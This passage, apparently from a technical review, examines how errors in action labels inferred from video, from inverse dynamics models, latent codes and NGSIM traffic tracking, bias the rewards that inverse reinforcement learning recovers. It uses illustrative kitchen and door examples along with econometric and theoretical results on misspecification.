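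In simulations with 128 numbers per observation and 8 per action, random noise spread evenly over the whole observation, like camera sensor noise, did little harm even at half the strength of the action's effect. Movement by other agents was more of a problem because it is concentrated in a few directions in the observation space. When this movement was half as strong as the action's effect, the code still captured the action first. When it was twice as strong, the code captured the other agents' movement first, and no code length kept that movement out.

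How predictably the person in the video behaves also matters. If a cook always does the same thing in the same situation, the predictor can work out the result from the earlier frame alone, so the code doesn't need to include her action. In the simulations, the more predictable the policy was, the less information the code contained about the actions. Zhang and colleagues suggest using videos of more random behaviour, since recordings of experts may not be enough. This is awkward for anyone studying preferences, because what a person does reliably is good evidence of what she wants, and the code tends to omit it and capture her occasional departures from routine instead.

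Neural networks have similar trouble with moving backgrounds. In *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) trained LAPO on videos of four simulated bodies, including a running cheetah and a walking humanoid. They collected 5,000 trajectories for each body and added background videos, camera shake and changes of colour. Because they knew the true actions, they could test the codes with a linear probe, a simple model trained to predict the action from the code.

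LAPO's codes were poor, and Nikulin and colleagues found that removing the limited codebook made them much better on clean videos but hardly changed them on videos with distractors. If the background explains the change between frames more easily than the action does, the bottleneck may even make the code describe the background instead.

Their improved method, LAOM, compares frames up to ten steps apart and no longer reconstructs every pixel. It also enlarges the code from 128 to 8,192 numbers. Together with random shifts and rotations of the images, these changes made the codes eight times better according to the probe. But the resulting policies at most doubled their scores, and did only slightly better than policies that copied the few labelled examples. The probe measures whether the code contains the action, but a code of 8,192 numbers can also contain nearly everything else that happened,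 so a policy trained to copy it has to copy a lot of irrelevant detail.

True action labels helped much more. When Nikulin and colleagues used labels for 2.5% of the data while learning the codes, the policies' scores rose 4.2-fold on average, to 44% of the score from cloning with every true label. In the linear simulations, Zhang and colleagues got good codes with labels for only 1% of the data, at noise levels that otherwise ruined the codes. In both cases the labels came from the same kind of behaviour as the unlabelled data. Labels for human video usually have to come from a robot or from other people, which brings back the problem of the training policy.

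*Segment to Focus* (Fechner, Adnan and colleagues, 2026) improves the codes without using action labels. Its method, MaskLAM, uses an existing image model to mark which pixels belong to the agent. During training, the predictor is penalised only for errors in those pixels, so including background information in the codes no longer improves its score. The encoder still receives the whole image, since what the agent touches can help explain how it moves.

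Fechner and colleagues measured the probe's error on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than always guessing the average action. For simulated robot arms in front of moving backgrounds, the mask reduced the error from 0.31 to 0.09, close to the 0.07 that LAPO achieved without distractors. For the four simulated bodies, the error fell from 0.51 to 0.23. Policies for those bodies rose from 8% to 36% of the expert's score, compared with 57% for a version of LAOM that had true labels.

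These tests used artificial distractors, and videos of people pose further difficulties. A mask that separates a cook from her kitchen still captures involuntary movements, such as a sneeze, along with the ones she chose. Masking may also help little with actions whose effects appear mostly outside the body, such as pressing a light switch, because the training objective excludes the pixels where the light comes on.

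### From positions to pedals

Research on driving often skips the IDM and calculates the actions directly. Software tracks each car through the video, and the change in its position gives its speed and acceleration, which stand in for the driver's use of the pedals. For three positions x, separated by a time step Δt, the acceleration is:

a = [x(t + Δt) − 2x(t) + x(t − Δt)] / Δt²

Dividing by the square of a small number magnifies any error in the positions. Thiemann, Treiber and Kesting (2008), in *Estimating Acceleration and Lane-Changing Dynamics Based on NGSIM Trajectory Data*, give the size of the effect. If the position errors are independent and have a standard deviation of σ, the variance of the calculated acceleration is 6σ²/Δt⁴. The 6 comes from squaring and adding the multipliers 1, −2 and 1. With errors of 0.1 m and ten frames a second, this gives

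√6 × 0.1 / 0.1² ≈ 24 m/s²

That is about two and a half times the acceleration due to gravity, even though the car may be moving at a steady speed.

Independent errors are as often positive as negative, so they cancel in an average of acceleration but not in an average of squares. Reward functions for drivers often contain squares. For example, *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2020) represents comfort by the square of the jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes. An error in either direction makes the ride look rougher, so the driver seems to care less about comfort than she does.

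The standard remedy is smoothing. Thiemann and colleagues replace each value with a weighted average of its neighbours, whose weights fall off exponentially with distance in time. They chose a smoothing width of 4 seconds for acceleration because it removed most of the noise. They note that it also smooths real acceleration a little.

The loss is substantial for short, sharp actions. Suppose a driver brakes at 6 m/s² for two seconds and otherwise keeps a steady speed. By their formula, her smoothed braking peaks at about 1.4 m/s². Her total loss of speed is unchanged but takes much longer, and the car seems to begin slowing several seconds before she touches the pedal, so an emergency stop looks like a cautious driver braking in anticipation.

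### What audits of the NGSIM data found

The best-known data of this kind come from Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM), a US government programme that filmed traffic from tall buildings. According to *Next Generation Simulation NGSIM Vehicle Trajectories and Supporting Data*, the programme's official data page, custom software extracted each vehicle's location from the video every tenth of a second. The two main motorway collections, from Interstate 80 and US-101 in California, date from 2005 and contain nearly 12,000 trajectories.

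Thiemann and colleagues found that two thirds of all accelerations in a prototype release of the NGSIM data were beyond ±3 m/s², with some drivers apparently switching between hard acceleration and hard braking several times a second. The figure was about 10% in later releases, but speeds clustered implausibly around certain values. *The highD Dataset* (2018), which introduced a rival collection filmed by drone, adds that the raw NGSIM tracks contain collisions that never happened. *On the assessment of vehicle trajectory data accuracy* (2011) calls the quality of such data and its effect on research "a vastly underestimated problem".

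Most early criticism relied on spotting implausible values. Coifman and Li (2017), in *A critical evaluation of the Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) vehicle trajectory dataset*, concluded that the errors were too severe to fix by cleaning the reported data. Coifman and Li (2022), in *A New Method for Validating and Generating Vehicle Trajectories*, explain that plausibility checks can't catch an error that looks like reasonable driving. Their method compares each reported track with the original video. For one truck, the error in the reported position ranged from 1.2 m in one direction to 7.3 m in the other. The reported accelerations of the vehicles they examined were zero most of the time, with large false peaks in between.

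Some of the errors occur at fixed places on the road. Most neighbouring NGSIM cameras had slightly overlapping views, but the developers thought the views met exactly. A vehicle crossing an overlap therefore seems to cover the same stretch of road twice, so its reported speed jumps and then drops back. Coifman and Li (2024), in *Partial trajectory method to align and validate successive video cameras*, found systematic errors in speed and acceleration at all six boundaries between the Interstate 80 cameras. Recording more traffic with the same set-up would have repeated these errors for every vehicle.

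Other errors depend on the traffic. When one car brakes, the cars behind it brake in turn, and the slowdown travels backwards along the road as a shockwave. *Spatial-Temporal Map Vehicle Trajectory Detection Using Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (2022) reports problems in the Interstate 80 data at almost every shockwave. For US-101, *Spatial-Temporal Deep Embedding for Vehicle Trajectory Reconstruction from High-Angle Video* (2022) found most of the trajectory errors in shockwaves. These errors matter because a driver's reaction to the car in front is some of the best evidence of how she weighs speed against safety, and reveals much more than her driving on an empty road.

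Researchers have inferred drivers' rewards from both collections. *Probabilistic Prediction of Interactive Driving Behavior via Hierarchical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) used 134 trajectories of cars merging onto Interstate 80. In *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Huang, Wu and Lv inferred separate reward functions for individual drivers on US-101. They smoothed the tracks over two-second windows, then estimated speed and acceleration from the smoothed positions.

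Huang and colleagues judged the inferred rewards by how closely the resulting trajectories matched the human ones in the data. This is a fair test of prediction, but tracking and smoothing errors could affect both sets of trajectories, and a reward that reproduced those errors would score well. They also fitted a separate reward to each driver, so data from other cars can't dilute the errors in one car's track. The audits give good reason to doubt the finer details of rewards inferred this way, such as how much a particular driver dislikes hard braking, but they don't show how far off any of the published rewards are.

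### Hidden, late and invisible actions

Sometimes the video doesn't show what happened. If a passer-by blocks the view of the door, the frames look the same whether the demonstrator pushed or waited. Bayes' rule then gives each action the same probability it had under the training policy, so every demonstrator would appear to push 80% of the time while the view was blocked.

When actions are inferred from tracked positions, the bias depends on how the analyst fills gaps in the track. Coifman and Li's 2022 study includes a traffic video in which two cars come to a stop and one hides the other for about 300 frames. The original data contain no positions for the hidden car during that time. Joining the two ends of the gap with a straight line would make the car appear to crawl forward at a slow, steady speed instead of stopping.

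Partial occlusion also causes errors. Fechner and colleagues hid a growing share of the agent's body during training, and at 75% the probe's error had more than doubled for codes trained without the mask. With the mask, the error barely changed, perhaps because the background could no longer dominate the codes as the body disappeared.

When an action's visible effect is delayed, the action is labeled too late, which can hide the reason for it. Suppose a man turns on the heating because the room is cold, and the only visible sign is a thermometer that starts to rise twenty minutes later. The moment when he was cold gets the label "did nothing", and he seems to turn the heating on when the room is already getting warmer.

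The IDM mostly misses actions that have no visible result, or labels them as whichever look-alike action was most common in its training data. An important example is a failed attempt, such as trying a locked door. The person wants to get through, but if the camera shows only the door, the video looks the same as if she had walked past. Checking whether the oven is off also changes nothing if it already is. Labels made from visible changes will therefore tend to understate how much effort people put into things that don't work out and how much care they take over things that were already fine.

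Differences between bodies add another bias. Kumar, Gupta and Malik (2019), in *Learning Navigation Subroutines from Egocentric Videos*, trained an IDM on a simulated robot's random movements and used it to label first-person videos of walks through buildings. The robot could turn 30 degrees left or right, move forward 40 cm or stay where it was. The walkers were software agents that Kumar and colleagues deliberately gave a different set of actions. They say each label is the action the robot should have taken to get from one image to the next, not the one the walker took.

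Such labels make sense for a robot that needs to find its way around, but they are a distorted record of the walker's choices. The IDM labels each movement as the robot's nearest available action, so a 10-degree turn becomes either a 30-degree turn or no turn. Pauses are distorted more, because the robot chose only between left, right and forward during its random practice. Under Bayes' rule, an action that the training policy never takes has a probability of zero, so this IDM labels every pause as some kind of movement.

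Latent codes don't automatically overcome differences between bodies. Nikulin and colleagues learned codes from videos of three of their simulated bodies, then trained policies with labelled data from the fourth. These policies were no better than policies trained on the labelled data alone.

The table sets out the direction of each bias and where it is likely to be largest.

| Source of error | Direction of the bias | Where it is largest |
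|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous change labelled by an IDM | Towards the training policy's habits | People who behave unlike the training policy |
| Latent codes with distractors | Towards the biggest movement in view | Small actions in busy scenes |
| Latent codes for predictable behaviour | Towards departures from routine | Experts and people with fixed habits |
| Acceleration from unsmoothed positions | Towards rougher, more erratic behaviour | High frame rates and poor tracking |
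| Smoothing | Towards gentler actions that start too early and last too long | Short, sharp actions such as emergency braking |
| Occlusion | Towards the training policy's habits, or towards steady movement if the analyst fills the gap with a straight line | Crowded scenes |
| Time lag | Towards a later time | Actions with slow effects |
| No visible trace | Towards doing nothing, or towards a common look-alike | Failed attempts, checks and small button presses |
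| Body mismatch | Towards movements the robot can make | Pauses, slight turns and other movements the robot lacks or never practised |

Several of these errors can affect the same moment. In a traffic jam, cars hide one another just as their drivers are braking, and smoothing then flattens the braking that the tracker does record. Both errors can make the drivers seem to brake more gently than they did, so the errors add up instead of cancelling.

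## How does a wrong action label change the inferred reward?

A reward learner uses the log-odds formula to infer preferences from how often each label occurs in each state. A labelling error changes those frequencies and therefore the inferred preferences. For a single choice, both changes are simple to calculate.

Take a state with two actions, A and B. Its confusion matrix comes down to two numbers. The miss rate, m, is the chance that the model labels an A as B, and the false-alarm rate, f, is the chance that it labels a B as A. The share of A among the labels is then:

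labelled share of A = (1 − m) × true share of A + f × true share of B

The two true shares add up to 1, so this simplifies to:

labelled share of A = f + (1 − m − f) × true share of A

With more than two actions, we can calculate each label's share by multiplying how often the person takes each action by the chance that the action receives that label, then adding the results.

The kitchen examples below use made-up numbers. Those before the discussion of sequences also set β to 1 and ignore future rewards, so the log-odds equal the difference in reward.

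### One choice at a time

Suppose a cook tastes the soup before serving it on 95 days out of 100, and the IDM has a 10% chance of mislabelling each day, whether or not she tastes. On average, it correctly labels 85.5 of the 95 tastings and mislabels 0.5 of the other 5 days as tastings, so the labels show tasting on 86 days. The log-odds of tasting fall from 2.94 to 1.82. She still appears to want to taste the soup, but only as much as a cook who skips it about one day in seven.

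Errors in one direction can reverse a preference. Suppose the woman with the pan scrubs on 55 evenings and soaks on 45. Her back sometimes hides the sink, so the IDM mistakes 20% of the scrubs for soaks, but it never mistakes a soak for a scrub. It therefore labels 11 scrubs as soaks, giving totals of 44 scrubs and 56 soaks. The log-odds go from 0.20 to −0.24, and she appears to prefer soaking, even though 89% of the labels are right. That is close to VPT's measured accuracy for key presses. The same miss rate would reverse the inferred preference of anyone who scrubs on more than 50% but less than 62.5% of evenings.

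Rare actions are especially easy to misjudge because the IDM has many more chances to add a false one than to miss a real one. Suppose a cook uses steel wool on a non-stick pan once in every hundred washes and a sponge otherwise, and the IDM confuses the two 5% of the time in each direction. The IDM then labels 5.9% of washes as steel wool, but about five in six of those used a sponge. The true odds against steel wool are 99 to 1, but the labels give 16 to 1, so her inferred aversion, measured as the natural log of the odds, shrinks from 4.60 to 2.77.

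However strong the aversion, the labelled share can't fall below the false-alarm rate of 5%. A second cook who uses steel wool once in ten thousand washes has a true aversion of 9.21, but the aversion inferred from the labels is 2.94. The labels shrink the difference between the two cooks from 4.6 units to less than 0.2. People rarely do the things they most want to avoid, so this error makes all such things look only mildly undesirable. A robot acting on either inferred reward might therefore ruin a pan to save a minute.

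Because BCO records only the most probable action, it can make the opposite error and leave steel wool out of the labels. The log-odds of steel wool are then minus infinity, and the learner will keep lowering the reward for steel wool unless the method prevents this.

### Why a different temperature does not absorb the errors

Equal errors in both directions can seem harmless. As long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, they never change which of two actions looks more common. If they also shrank all log-odds by the same fraction, a lower β would account for them, and the person would merely seem a little careless. But they shrink strong preferences more than weak ones, as these figures for 10% errors in each direction show:

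| True share of A | Labelled share of A | True log-odds | Log-odds from the labels | Fraction that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 54% | 0.20 | 0.16 | 80% |
| 80% | 74% | 1.39 | 1.05 | 75% |
| 95% | 86% | 2.94 | 1.82 | 62% |
| 99% | 89.2% | 4.60 | 2.11 | 46% |

Wrong labels can reverse the ranking of options that the person never had to choose between on film. Suppose a cook picks oven gloves over a tea towel 99% of the time, rinses the rice 85% of the time and warms the plates 85% of the time. The gloves are worth 4.60 to her, and the rinsing and warming are worth 1.73 each, or 3.47 together. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the gloves appear to be worth 2.11 and the two jobs 2.53 together. An assistant that has time either to fetch the gloves or to do both jobs should fetch the gloves, but the inferred reward is higher for doing both jobs. Changing β can't correct this, because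 it multiplies all three rewards by the same amount.

With three or more actions, balanced errors can change the order of the inferred rewards. Suppose the woman scrubs the pan on 38% of evenings, soaks it on 36% and wipes it out with a cloth on 26%. Scrubbing looks like wiping, and the IDM mistakes 30% of each for the other. Scrubbing then appears in the labels on 34.4% of evenings, less often than soaking, which stays at 36%. The order would not change if the IDM's errors were equally common for every action and spread evenly over the other labels, but models tend to confuse actions that look alike.

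Labeling errors that depend on the situation can make a learner infer a preference the person doesn't have. Suppose she scrubs 60% of the time by day and by night, and the IDM makes no errors in daylight but mislabels 30% of scrubs as soaks in dim light. She then appears to scrub 60% of the time by day and 42% by night. A learner that takes lighting into account will infer that she dislikes scrubbing in the dark.

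### What economists have found in misclassified choices

Economists have worked on this problem for decades because survey answers contain the same kind of error. A respondent may misunderstand a question about whether she changed jobs, or the interviewer may tick the wrong box.

The economists' models are also closely related to IRL. A logit model predicts a yes-or-no choice from a person's circumstances, using a weighted sum of them as the log-odds. If future rewards play no part in the choice, this is the Boltzmann formula, and the weights are reward weights. A probit model is similar but uses a slightly different curve to convert the sum into a probability. The economists' results therefore concern something much closer to a reward than label accuracy or a robot's success rate is, although the data do not come from video.

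In an ordinary regression, random error in the outcome makes the estimates less precise, but they are still right on average. This holds, for example, when people misremember their weekly hours and the errors are unrelated to everything else. *Mismeasured Variables in Econometric Analysis* (Hausman, 2001) contrasts this with yes-or-no outcomes, where the estimates are inconsistent, meaning that they converge to the wrong values even with unlimited data. This happens because a wrong yes-or-no label is always the opposite of the true one, so the error depends on the truth.

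Hausman, Abrevaya and Scott-Morton (1998), in *Misclassification of the dependent variable in a discrete-response setting*, also worked out a correction. An ordinary logit or probit finds the weights that make the recorded answers most probable, on the assumption that every answer is right. The corrected version replaces the probability of a true yes with the probability of a recorded one:

P(recorded yes) = f + (1 − m − f) × P(true yes)

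It then estimates m and f along with the weights. This works if the choice model is right, the two error rates are the same for everyone, and they add up to less than 1. If they add up to exactly 1, a recorded yes is equally likely whether the true answer is yes or no, so the answers contain no information. If they add up to more than 1, a recorded yes is more likely when the true answer is no.

The factor 1 − m − f is the fraction of a real difference in behaviour that remains in the labels, which is 0.8 for the soup. In the door example, where impatient people supplied the training data for a patient demonstrator, the IDM labelled 17.9% of pushes as waits and 71.4% of waits as pushes, so the factor is 1 − 0.179 − 0.714, or about 0.11. If the demonstrator pushed 40% of the time instead of 20%, the labelled rate would rise only from 73.6% to 75.7%. Someone who never pushed would appear to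 push 71% of the time, and someone who always pushed would appear to do so 82% of the time. Everyone would seem to prefer pushing, and it would take a lot of video to tell them apart.

Hausman reports simulations in which misclassifying as few as 2% of answers caused significant bias. He and his colleagues also applied the correction to a US survey question about changing jobs. They estimated that the survey had misclassified 6% of the people who kept their jobs and 31% of those who changed them. A more flexible method gave estimates of 4% and 40%. Allowing for errors changed many of the model's weights by large amounts. The researchers estimated the error rates from the survey answers alone, without checking them against employers' records.

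*Unemployment Benefits and Labor Market Transitions* (Poterba and Summers, 1995) extends the multinomial logit model, which covers choices among more than two options, to allow for classification errors. It takes the error rates from data collected to check the accuracy of survey responses.

### When the errors depend on the circumstances

If the error rates are the same for everyone, the factor 1 − m − f shrinks the effect of every circumstance on the probability of a yes by the same proportion, so the effects keep their signs and relative sizes. *Misclassification in Binary Choice Models* (Meyer and Mittag, 2014) derives formulas for the bias when the errors are related to people's circumstances, including ones the researcher hasn't observed, and finds that the signs and relative sizes are then no longer guaranteed to hold. Even with constant error rates, the weights in a probit model may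 not keep their signs and relative sizes. The table of log-odds shows a similar problem for the logit, where equal shrinkage of the probabilities shrinks the preferences unequally.

Meyer and Mittag also tested corrections that assume the errors are unrelated to circumstances. When that assumption was false, the corrections made the bias worse in every case tested. The same could happen with inferred action labels, because their error rates usually depend on the lighting, the traffic or the person.

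Another version of the bias formula comes from Denteh and Nguimkeu (2025), in *Estimating Program Participation with Partial Validation*. For a logit model, the pull on the weights from each situation is proportional to:

(false yeses − missed yeses) × the circumstances of that situation

If the IDM adds more false scrubs than it misses real ones when guests are in the house, the learner will overestimate how much guests make her want to scrub. The bias disappears if the number of false scrubs equals the number of missed scrubs in every situation, but a researcher who has only the IDM's labels can't check this.

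Denteh and Nguimkeu ran simulations with 5,000 people at a time, repeated 250 times. Four circumstances affected a yes-or-no choice, and the chance of a wrong answer depended on three of those circumstances, on a fourth factor and on unobserved influences related to the choice itself. An ordinary probit model that ignored the errors gave these average weights:

| True weight | 5% missed, 5% false | 5% missed, 20% false | 20% missed, 20% false |
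|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| −0.5 | −0.20 | −0.02 | −0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | −0.07 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.22 |

With only 5% false yeses and 5% missed yeses, every weight shrank by more than half, and they shrank unevenly. The first weight should have been four times the third but came out about five and a half times as large. With 20% false yeses, the third weight changed sign. Raising missed yeses to 20% as well brought it back to zero, because the two kinds of error partly cancelled.

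They also simulated correcting every false yes while leaving each no unchecked. This corrected the signs of the weights but not their sizes. With 5% of yeses still missed, the third weight was about 0.68 instead of 0.5, and with 20% missed it was above 0.8. Someone who reviewed all the clips labelled "scrub" but none labelled "soak" could similarly overestimate the strength of some of the woman's preferences.

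Real surveys show the same problems in a milder form. *Errors in Survey Reporting and Imputation* (Meyer, Mittag and Goerge, 2020) compared survey answers about food stamps, a US benefit for people on low incomes, with government records from Illinois and Maryland. Of the households that received food stamps, 23% did not appear as recipients in one major survey, 35% in another and 50% in a third. In all three surveys, under 2% of other households falsely reported receiving them.

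The errors depended on who was answering. In most of the samples, recipient households headed by someone aged 50 or over were 12 to 15 percentage points more likely to be missing from the survey's count of recipients. Older people therefore seemed more reluctant to claim food stamps than they were, because some who received them didn't report it. In the survey with the most errors, single parents in Illinois appeared 5 percentage points more likely than married parents to receive the benefit, but the gap in the records was 13 points.

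Meyer and colleagues then fitted the same models to the survey answers and to the records. Of 115 estimated effects, 21 changed sign, but most of the statistically significant effects stayed significant. The team judged the overall picture from the surveys to be fairly accurate qualitatively. This suggests that some conclusions can hold even with heavy misclassification, though the sizes of the effects are less trustworthy than their directions.

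An accurate total gave little protection against estimated effects with the wrong sign. The survey that missed the fewest recipients overstated the number of households on food stamps by only 3%, partly because false reports of receipt offset missed ones, yet 6 of its 27 effects had the wrong sign. Another survey understated the total by 24%, but only 4 of its 46 effects had the wrong sign. The comparison is rough because the models differed somewhat between surveys, but it shows why a plausible total number of scrubs is not enough reason to trust an IDM's labels.

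Survey respondents make errors because of things like forgetfulness and embarrassment, which don't apply to an IDM. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* is closer to the IDM case in this respect, because its labels come from software.

In one simulation in this 2023 paper, a correction removed only part of the bias when the label errors depended on a factor that the correction left out.

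### A wrong label in a sequence

When actions have lasting consequences, a label is also evidence about the future the person was trying to bring about. A wrong label can therefore distort even a state-only reward, which depends only on the situations reached.

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features of the state, such as whether the pan is clean. Likelihood-based IRL searches for the weights that make the labelled actions most probable. It starts with a guess and repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that most increases this probability, called the gradient.

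For a Boltzmann-rational person, the logarithm of the probability of action a in state s is:

ln P(a | s) = β × [ Q(s, a) − V(s) ]

Here Q is the value of the action, and V is the value of being in the state, which combines the values of all the actions available there. Raising the weight on clean pans raises Q by the number of clean pans that the action is expected to lead to. Write F(s, a) for these expected future features, assuming that she afterwards behaves as the current weights predict. Write F̄(s) for the average of F over the actions that the current weights predict in that state. Adding up all the steps gives:

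gradient = β × Σ [ F(sₜ, ãₜ) − F̄(sₜ) ]

The label ã determines which future the algorithm credits her with wanting. If the IDM replaces a true action a with ã, the gradient changes by:

β × [ F(s, ã) − F(s, a) ]

Suppose a person in the video scrubs a pan and the inverse dynamics model (IDM) labels the action as soaking. The fitted reward then shifts towards favouring a pan left in water overnight, even if the next frame shows a clean pan. Confusing two actions does no harm to a state-only reward if both lead to the same expected future, as when the IDM mistakes scrubbing with the left hand for scrubbing with the right. A test of label accuracy would still count that mistake the same as confusing scrubbing with soaking.

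The door gives a more striking example. Suppose the demonstrator cares only about whether the door ends up open or shut, perhaps because a cat might get out. Pushing opens it 90% of the time and waiting 60%, so pushing raises the chance of an open door by 0.3. The log-odds of pushing are therefore:

ln [ P(push) / P(wait) ] = 0.3 × (value of open − value of shut)

She actually pushes 20% of the time, so her log-odds of pushing are −1.39 and an open door is worth 4.6 units less to her than a shut one. The labels show her pushing 73.6% of the time, which gives log-odds of 1.02, so an open door appears to be worth 3.4 units more to her than a shut one. An assistant acting on this inferred reward would open the door for her and let the cat out.

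Dividing by 0.3 also magnifies the error. The labels shift the log-odds by 2.4 but the inferred value of an open door by 8. This magnification grows as the consequences of the two actions become more similar, and actions with similar consequences are often the hardest for an IDM to distinguish.

### Errors that spread to other moments

A wrong label on one choice can change the inferred reward for another that the IDM labelled perfectly. Suppose the woman leaves the pan to soak on 90% of evenings, then washes it on 95% of the following mornings and leaves it in the sink on the other 5%. A learner has to fix some reward as a reference point, so we set the reward for leaving the pan in the morning to zero. We also assume that no further reward follows if she scrubs it the night before, ignore discounting, and keep β at 1.

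Under the economists' reading of the formula, the value of reaching the morning with a soaked pan is minus the logarithm of the probability that she leaves it, which is −ln 0.05, or about 3.00. The log-odds of soaking over scrubbing in the evening, 2.20, include this future value. Subtracting it gives −0.80, so the reward for soaking itself is 0.80 lower than the reward for scrubbing. She soaks the pan despite the lower reward because it makes the wash easier in the morning.

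Now suppose the IDM labels every evening correctly but mislabels each morning action 10% of the time. She appears to leave the pan on 14% of mornings, which lowers the inferred value of a soaked pan to 1.97. The inferred reward for soaking is then 2.20 − 1.97 = 0.23 higher than the reward for scrubbing. She now seems to enjoy soaking pans for its own sake, because the lower value of a soaked pan explains less of her evening soaking.

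### When the labels drop out

Some IRL methods avoid action labels by comparing the situations on film with the situations that a candidate reward predicts. If every action has a certain result and the reward depends only on the state, a simple version gives each possible path through the states a probability proportional to:

exp(β × weights × total features along the path)

Taking the logarithm and working out how it changes with the weights gives:

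gradient = β × (features on film − features the model expects)

The fit stops improving when the two totals match. The label ã does not appear in this gradient, so a wrong label can't affect it. The same matching rule can also work when actions have uncertain results, if the algorithm knows the transition probabilities.

In the video, the door opens 66% of the time. It would open 60% of the time if the person never pushed, and each percentage point of pushing adds 0.3 percentage points. Only a pushing rate of 20% matches the video. From that rate, the algorithm correctly infers, without using any action labels, that an open door is worth 4.6 units less than a shut one.

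Comparing the two gradients shows where the labels do their damage. If each demonstration has a definite end and there is no discounting, they are related as follows:

gradient from labels = gradient from matching + β × Σ (future the label predicts − future expected from the next state on film)

The extra terms average to zero when the labels and transition probabilities are correct, because the outcomes on film then match, on average, what the actions should have produced, but they may not when the labels are wrong. In the door example, someone who pushed as often as the labels indicate would see the door open 82% of the time, but on film it opens 66% of the time. An algorithm that fits only the labels doesn't compare these two rates.

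If the reward includes effort, jerk or any other property of the action itself, as many rewards for drivers do, a matching algorithm has to estimate those quantities from the video, which reintroduces the errors.

The transition probabilities also must be estimated from something other than the faulty labels. If the learner doesn't know how the door behaves and estimates it from the labelled video, pushing appears to open the door 77% of the time and waiting 36%, because the IDM is more likely to record a push when the door opens. To match the 66% of the time the door opens on film, the demonstrator would have to push 73.6% of the time, the same rate as in the labels. The learner then infers that an open door is worth 2.5 units more to her than a shut one, which again results in the cat getting out.

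## How large can the error in the reward become?

An IDM that got 89% of its labels right still reversed the woman's apparent preference between scrubbing and soaking. Researchers have proved several theorems about how large such errors can become in general. The theorems concern misspecification, a mismatch between how a learner assumes its data arose and how they actually arose. The researchers were mostly considering mistaken assumptions about people, such as assuming that someone plans ahead when she is short-sighted.

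The same mathematics can describe label errors. A behavioural model is a rule that turns a reward function into a policy, such as the Boltzmann formula. When an IDM supplies the actions, the rule that produces them combines the woman's choices with the IDM's errors. Even if she is perfectly Boltzmann-rational, the combined rule generally isn't, so a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality has the wrong behavioural model. Applying the theorems to inferred action labels is an extension that the original work didn't consider or test.

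The learner usually has no sign of the problem, because some reward will fit almost any behaviour perfectly. For example, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) describes a method that trains an ordinary classifier to predict a person's actions and then calculates rewards from its predictions. If the classifier were trained on an IDM's labels, the method would recover the reward of someone who took the labelled actions.

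### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Comparing two reward functions number by number is misleading. Doubling every reward makes a large numerical difference but changes no decisions. A function that gives a reward of 0.01 only for scrubbing is numerically very close to one that gives 0.01 only for soaking, but the two favour opposite actions.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use a measure called the STARC distance, which compares how two rewards rank policies. It first removes differences that never affect the ranking. Potential shaping and shifting reward among an action's possible outcomes produce a whole family of equivalent rewards, and core(R) is the member of that family with the smallest length (the square root of the sum of its squared numbers). Dividing core(R) by its length removes differences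 of scale. The distance is then:

d(R₁, R₂) = ½ × ‖ core(R₁)/‖core(R₁)‖ − core(R₂)/‖core(R₂)‖ ‖

The double bars stand for length. A distance of 0 means that the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart, so an inferred reward at that distance from the truth is little better than a guess. If someone switches to a policy that the inferred reward ranks higher, the true reward they can lose is at most proportional to the distance, so a small distance limits the harm.

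The woman in the pan example scrubs the pan on 38% of evenings, soaks it on 36% and wipes it on 26%, and the IDM often confuses scrubbing and wiping. For a single choice like this, core(R) is the reward minus its average. After scaling, her true rewards for the three actions are 0.50, 0.31 and −0.81, and the rewards inferred from the labels are 0.24, 0.56 and −0.80. The inferred rewards wrongly rank soaking above scrubbing, but the distance between the two sets is fairly small, at 0.18, because she was nearly indifferent between those actions. In the door example the distance is 1, since the labels reverse her only preference.

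### Why a small labelling error guarantees little

Suppose a learner assumes one model of behaviour, but its data come from a different behaviour. Skalse and Abate call the model ε-robust to that behaviour if the learner always infers a reward within ε of the true one. The learner must also get within ε when the model is correct, and the data must always be possible under the model. The definition assumes unlimited data and covers every reward the person might have, so a model that fails for even one reward is not ε-robust.

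They then prove that a model is robust to every small change in the observed policy if and only if rewards that are far apart always produce policies that are far apart. If two very different rewards produce almost the same policy, a small error can turn one policy into the other, and the learner will infer the wrong reward.

No continuous behavioural model has this property if the person could have any reward. A model is continuous if a tiny numerical change in the reward causes only a tiny change in the policy, as in the Boltzmann model. Suppose two women each get 10 points every evening whatever they do. The first gets another 0.01 for scrubbing, and the second gets another 0.01 for soaking. The distance between their rewards is 1, the maximum. With β = 1, the first woman scrubs on 50.25% of evenings and the second on 49.75%. An IDM that mistakes one scrub in a hundred for a soak would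 make the first woman look like the second.

This example isn't very worrying, because neither woman cares much how the pan gets clean. Skalse and Abate say something similar about rewards close to zero, but they show that excluding small rewards does not solve the problem. The 10 points illustrate why, because they make the reward large without making the preference any stronger.

Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards in other ways might avoid some of their negative results. For a Boltzmann-rational person, it is enough to set a lower and an upper limit on the length of core(R), which measures how strong her preferences are. The upper limit is necessary because someone with very strong preferences takes one action almost every time, which reveals little about how she ranks the others. Between the limits, rewards more than ε apart produce policies that differ by at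 least some minimum amount, so a policy error below that minimum can't move the inferred reward more than ε from the truth. But that minimum may be far below the error rate of any real IDM.

### Errors that leave the best policy unchanged

If the learner's only error is assuming the wrong temperature parameter β, it infers a rescaled version of the true reward, and the STARC distance between the two is 0. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) proves that this is the only kind of misspecification under which the Boltzmann model always recovers the full ranking of policies.

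The labels can contain many more errors if we only need the inferred reward to have the same best policies as the true one. The best action in each state must still be the most frequent one in the data, and every action must have a nonzero probability. An IDM that mislabels 10% of scrubs and 10% of soaks meets these conditions when those are the only two actions. The IDM that missed 20% of scrubs did not meet them for the woman who scrubbed on 55% of evenings.

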